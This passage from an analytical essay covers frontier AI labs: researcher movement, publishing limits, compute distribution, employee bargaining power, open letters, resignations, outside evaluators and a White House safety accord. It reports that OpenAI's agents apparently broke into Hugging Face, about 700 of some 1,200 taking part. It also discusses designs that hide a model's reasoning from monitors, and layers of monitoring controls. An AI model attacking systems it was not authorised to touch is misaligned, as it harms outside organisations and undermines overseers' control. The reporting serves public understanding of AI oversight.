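Zeki's growth rates of 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI give a q of about 7% at Anthropic and 21% at OpenAI. This is only a rough check, because the growth rates are averages over several years, but it suggests that Anthropic really was better at keeping people, as well as hiring faster.

Many of those who leave join another frontier lab. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year before August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. These options give a researcher a strong position in a dispute with an employer, but three of the most likely new employers are also frontier labs with their own secrets and commercial plans. DeepMind's hiring position has weakened most in its home region. In 2022–23 it made 49% of the research and engineering hires that Zeki tracked in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. By 2025–26 it made 18.6%, and much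 of the lost share went to Anthropic and the French company Mistral.

### Rules about publishing

DeepMind's losses coincided with stricter rules on what its staff may publish. Besides the six-month embargo on some papers, it introduced a tougher internal review that made it harder to publish work revealing a valuable technique or exposing a weakness in a Google product, according to the Financial Times report that Nolan describes. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and had updated its policies to support that.

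The embargo matters because methods improve quickly. Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms make training three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a university that learned of every improvement six months late would need about 1.7 times as much compute for the same result. DeepMind's rule has a smaller effect because it covers only some papers from one company, but similar rules at several labs could bring the effect closer to that figure. The limits on publishing product weaknesses may do more harm, because outsiders who could look for the same faults often lack access to the system.

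Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to people who want an academic career. One former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". But the rules can't explain why so many left for Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, which also have secrets to protect. Current and former staff also mentioned low morale, large cash offers, and shares in companies that were about to go public.

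### China's labs

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about a million H100-equivalents. Anthropic alone was probably using slightly more than that. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and chips smuggled into China despite American export controls. One study estimated that smugglers brought in more than 100,000 A100s and H100s in 2024. Even if all were H100s, 100,000 would add only about a tenth to the total. Rented chips could make a larger difference, but nobody has a good count of them.

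With this small share, Chinese organisations produced 30 of the notable models of 2025, compared with 50 from the United States. Alibaba alone released 11, one fewer than Google. China also had 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, up from 33 in 2021. These figures are evidence against the view that a country's share of chips determines its share of research. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that access to compute determines who is at the frontier, since a model can be notable and still be months behind the best.

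The divide between companies and universities may also be smaller in China. Besiroglu and colleagues found that Chinese organisations accounted for a notable fraction of the large models trained outside industry. They mention the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-sponsored lab that gives researchers unusually generous funding and compute. But their data end in 2022, and the Chinese models that have attracted the most attention since then, such as DeepSeek's, come from companies.

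### Countries without large clusters

Most countries have no frontier lab and no computing cluster that could support one. South Korea produced five notable models in 2025, the most after the United States and China. Canada, France and the United Kingdom produced one each.

*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes how the obstacles reinforce each other in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Universities there often lack both advanced computers and specialist teachers. People who do get the training can earn more abroad, and when they leave, there are fewer teachers for the next students. Only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet, so there is also less local text and speech to train a model on.

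Building data centres in these countries wouldn't necessarily help their researchers, because a foreign cloud company can put its chips where electricity is cheap and rent them all to an American lab. Local researchers need access to the chips at a price they can afford. Americans at small colleges have the same problem, but usually have more money. A respondent from Oman told Khandelwal and colleagues that it was challenging to find GPUs anywhere in the Middle East, even though some governments in the region are very rich.

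According to Stanford HAI, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. Some who would have moved there may now stay at home, but others may go to countries such as Switzerland and Singapore, which have the most AI researchers and developers per head. The decline therefore doesn't necessarily benefit the countries they leave.

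Teams far from the frontier can do better than the large labs on problems those labs neglect. Stanford HAI reports that a model from the Arabic-speaking region scored higher on Arabic tests than OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Performance gaps between languages are even wider for dialects. Several leading models lost nearly half their accuracy on a common-sense test when the questions were in a regional Slovenian dialect instead of standard Slovenian.

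## What researchers and outsiders can do to change the direction of AI

Most people don't have a cluster that can train a frontier model, but some of them can still affect what the labs build. One way is to do research. By the earlier estimate, one more technical employee brings the field's work forward by about 13 minutes a year. People can also try to change what a system is for, how carefully its makers test and supervise it, or who may use it and switch it off. Those changes may not speed up progress, and may even slow it.

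Models that reason at length usually write their reasoning out in words, which lets people check it for signs of misbehaviour. A looped Transformer passes its internal numbers through the same layers several times before it writes anything, so people can read less of its reasoning. According to *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a November 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI has experimented with this design. An engineer there could speed AI up by making the design 5% faster, or make AI easier to supervise by persuading the company to drop it, though the model might then be weaker.

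### Why employees have bargaining power

The blog post argues that there are so few skilled AI researchers that a lab would negotiate with a dozen of its best if they threatened to leave, even if the law didn't require it. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, gives a second reason in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*. He explains that many people at the labs want to do the right thing, and that the companies worry they will struggle to hire if their staff decide they are "the bad guys".

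Scarce researchers have far more power as a group than individually. In the earlier example, the better of two candidates for a job at Anthropic was worth $24 million a year more than the other. Anthropic took in about $3.7 billion a month in the first nine months of 2026. If the better candidate demanded extra safety tests that cost $37 million, or 1% of one month's revenue, the company would save money by letting her go and hiring the other candidate. If 50 people like her made the demand together, refusing could cost the company $1.2 billion a year, and probably more, because it would run out of good replacements.

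American labour law also protects groups better than individuals. When two or more employees act together over working conditions, the law treats this as "concerted activity" and their employer can't legally fire them for it, though it can hire replacements during a strike. A strike to protect humanity from AI wouldn't qualify, but Astral Codex Ten points out that many safety demands also concern the workplace, such as protection for whistleblowers, staffing of safety teams, and limits on AI that would automate the researchers' own jobs.

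Organised staff at two labs might even agree to refuse the same dangerous work. Their employers would find this harder, because they fear that agreeing to slow down would break antitrust law. The blog post concedes that an agreement between the staff might also be on the border of legality.

### When bargaining power fails

A threat to resign means little to an employer that wants fewer people. In November 2026, current and former Microsoft employees were circulating a letter that demanded, among other things, a say in how the company builds and uses AI. The Free Press Journal's *'Working Here Is Joyless & Demoralising'* reports that Microsoft had just offered about 60,000 people, more than a quarter of its staff, money to leave. AI agents could eventually weaken researchers' leverage in the same way by reducing the need for them. According to Astral Codex Ten, this could begin as soon as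 2027. That seems early, given how often agents still need help, but agents could help a lab hold out longer against a strike well before they could permanently replace the strikers.

Being paid in company shares makes employees less willing to bargain. An employee with $10 million in shares who supports a slowdown would lose $1 million if it cut the shares' value by 10%. This matters more than usual at Anthropic and OpenAI, because both have been preparing to sell shares to the public. But an employee who has already sold enough shares to live on can afford to resign.

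Confidentiality makes it hard for employees to prove their case. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during METR's investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it fired him for communicating with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". OpenAI replied, in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, that all three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it hadn't fired them for raising concerns.

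The three also denied being the source of a press report about OpenAI's less monitorable designs, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Outsiders can't judge who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. The researchers said the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. That claim serves their interests, but employees who can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are allowed have good reason to avoid them all.

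Colleagues may also disagree. In *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*, Andrias, a law professor, notes that only 1.3% of workers in American professional and technical services belong to a union. Many tech workers identify with management and are very well paid. Concern about the military use of AI has overcome this in some places, and was one reason Google DeepMind's British staff decided to unionise in 2026.

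### Three collective demands

Employees have made many demands of AI companies, and three of the best-known had very different results.

| Action | Demand | Signatories | Share of workforce | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven protest, 2018 | Google should leave a Pentagon drone project | About 4,000 | Just under 5% of Alphabet | Google didn't renew the contract |
| OpenAI staff letter, November 2023 | The board should resign and reinstate Sam Altman | About 730 | 95% | Altman returned within five days |
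| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | The US government should support work on ways to pace AI | 1,134 at launch | About 10% at Anthropic, 5–8% at OpenAI, 2% at Google and DeepMind | OpenAI and Anthropic backed it, but no pacing mechanism was working by mid-November |

About 4,000 people signed a letter against Project Maven, which used machine learning to analyse drone footage. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had roughly 85,000 employees at the time. Staff also challenged executives at company meetings, and about a dozen resigned. Google then announced that it wouldn't renew the contract, and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Andrias treats this as proof that tech workers who act together have real power over what their companies build.

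But the concession cost Google little, since press reports put the contract's initial value at about $15 million and Alphabet's annual revenue was over $100 billion. Other contractors continued working on Maven, so the protest changed what Google built much more than what the Pentagon received. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025. The following year, more than 600 of its employees asked the chief executive to refuse all classified military work.

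The OpenAI letter had a much larger effect. The board had fired Altman after he allegedly misled its members. According to *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, 95% of staff signed a demand for the board to resign and bring him back. The company had about 770 employees, so about 730 signed. Their threat to leave was credible because Microsoft had offered them all jobs, and three of the four directors who had removed Altman soon lost their seats.

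Conditions were unusually good for the staff. They had one simple demand and another employer ready to hire them. A planned sale of employees' shares depended on the company surviving, so the demand also served their financial interests. But employee power can work against caution as well as for it. The letter strengthened a chief executive against the board responsible for supervising him. Four employees known for their concern about safety, including the head of alignment, Jan Leike, appear not to have signed it, although Leike did call on the board to resign. All four had left by mid-May 2024.

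In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of several frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The statement had 1,134 signatures when Stan (2026) reported the launch on 28 July in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and it passed 1,200 the next day.

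The best breakdown by company comes from the researcher Andrew Trask, whose figures the blogger Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*: 546 signatories at Anthropic (9.8% of staff), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google and DeepMind (1.9%). Trask took staff numbers from LinkedIn, which listed 10,473 people at OpenAI. Based on the earlier estimate of 4,500 to 7,000, OpenAI's share was closer to 5% to 8%. Based on Anthropic's own staff total, its share was at least 10%.

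Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed the request, and the two companies endorsed it, so it was hardly a revolt. The signatories also didn't all want the same thing. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes OpenAI's Joshua Achiam, who didn't know what form the tools should take, and Google's Danny Sawyer, who thought pacing might do more harm than good but preferred having a plan to panicking. The vague wording drew more signatures because people like them could sign, but it left little that anyone could hold a company to.

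John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at another lab, thought the letter would help create "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. A researcher who favours slowing down may say nothing if she thinks she is the only one. Once she sees a thousand names on the letter, and knows that her managers have seen them too, she risks less by speaking.

Companies and governments have taken some steps since then. In September, Dario Amodei called for a slower pace and Altman agreed. Six companies signed an accord on safety controls at the White House later that month, and the two labs have since given outside evaluators more access. The American and Chinese governments discussed a system for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, but according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), it still wasn't operating in mid-November. Such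 a system would help in a crisis, but it isn't designed to control the pace of development. The declaration the United States signed with nine partners in November concerns supply chain security.

It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused. Gold (2026) notes in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face only a week earlier. That incident would have put pressure on companies and politicians even if nobody had signed the letter.

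### What can be traced to a resignation

Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that his team had been "struggling for compute" even though the company had promised it a fifth of its computing power. OpenAI closed the team the same week, so his resignation didn't get it more computing power. By August, nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left, according to a former researcher quoted in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). People who leave in protest also can no longer object from inside the company.

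Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, helped change the company's exit terms. When he left in 2024, he was prepared to give up his equity to stay free to criticise the company. The news site Vox then reported that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between their shares and the right to speak. Within days, OpenAI said it would release most former employees from those terms. His effect is unusually clear because the complaint concerned one contract clause, which the company could easily delete, but the change still took press coverage as well as his resignation.

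The resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon appeared to have larger consequences, but the causal link is weaker. He quit publicly on 8 September 2026, accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that safety researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind voiced their own fears in public that week, and that Altman told staff OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Amodei published his essay that Saturday.

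Coxon very likely affected the timing. One Anthropic employee wrote that Coxon had taken "the group chat public", which suggests that he voiced opinions many colleagues already held. But TechCrunch reported on 15 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been discussing safety for weeks, so the talks began before he resigned. A list of famous resignations also leaves out the many less prominent people who have left AI companies over safety without visible effect.

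### What outsiders have changed

People who have never worked at a frontier lab have also changed how labs behave, mostly by finding things out or writing rules.

The best recent example from evaluation is METR's access to Anthropic. In October 2026, six METR employees received company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* explains the terms. Customer data, legally privileged material, and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risk, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly dispute those redactions without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does.

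METR's influence on standards is visible in the same negotiations. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. The day before the agreement, METR proposed that all developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and disclose what they have withheld. Anthropic can't have drawn up its terms overnight in response, but they meet part of the proposal by giving METR the right to publish and to challenge redactions. The proposals are still only one evaluator's, and Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. Those in its lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish.

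Hugging Face made the year's most important disclosure of a fault when it publicly reported an attack on 16 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, and METR later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Outsiders could notice the break-in without frontier compute, but METR needed OpenAI's records to explain it.

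Legislators have the most direct power. New York finalised its RAISE Act in 2026, and from January 2027 the act will require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. But labs can push back. According to Wiblin, Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill that would have overridden most of the leading state laws on AI, including New York's. After the text leaked and critics attacked it, the company promised to let states keep some powers, such as setting standards for evaluators. When Wiblin wrote, Anthropic hadn't offered to let states halt the training of a dangerous model.

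### Few companies to press, and few people deciding

The simplest argument that concentration helps people who want to change AI's direction is that fewer pairs of developers might have to trust each other. Five developers of frontier models make ten pairs, while the 72 AGI projects that Fitzgerald and colleagues counted in 2020 would make 2,556. Concentration also means that a regulator has only a few companies to inspect, and that employees at two or three of them can affect much of frontier development.

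The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is evidence for this. In one meeting, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a single page describing four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, a team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* makes the best case for the accord. Companies can adapt the controls as the technology changes, which is harder with a detailed law. And because the promises are public, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that breaks them.

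Connor Martin, who used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies for the US Treasury, is much less impressed. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he points out that the signatories say they "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls, words a government lawyer would strike from a real agreement. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* adds that the page names no auditors, penalties or supervising agency.

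The text gives the Cato Institute's argument a little more support than Martin acknowledges. ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes a later sentence in which the companies say they are "committed to doing this". That might help the commission in court, but a company could meet the commitment by using a very sympathetic auditor.

Martin's stronger point is that a lab won't move staff and chips from capabilities to safety until extra safety work pays at least as well as making models more capable, and the accord doesn't change the return on either. If he is right, the small number of companies to press is little help until somebody can make recklessness expensive.

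Wiblin objects to concentrated control over AI on democratic grounds. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the federal government could stop a training run only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded one court in Washington that the danger was imminent, and the order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin understands why Anthropic doesn't want to give broad powers to an administration that has been hostile to it, but he thinks a few people at one company, one official and one judge shouldn't decide whether to risk everyone's lives. He would give state governments a say too. Control can be even more concentrated within a company. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so neither staff nor other investors can outvote him.

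The two readings agree that a few executives matter enormously, but disagree about whether anyone else can make them give something up. The best test so far is how the labs have treated evaluators. In September, Amodei promised to give evaluators access like that of employees, and Altman pledged to match it. Anthropic began providing this access within five weeks. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes these agreements because nobody forced the company to sign them, but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. If they do, the accord gives nobody the power to make OpenAI keep that pledge.
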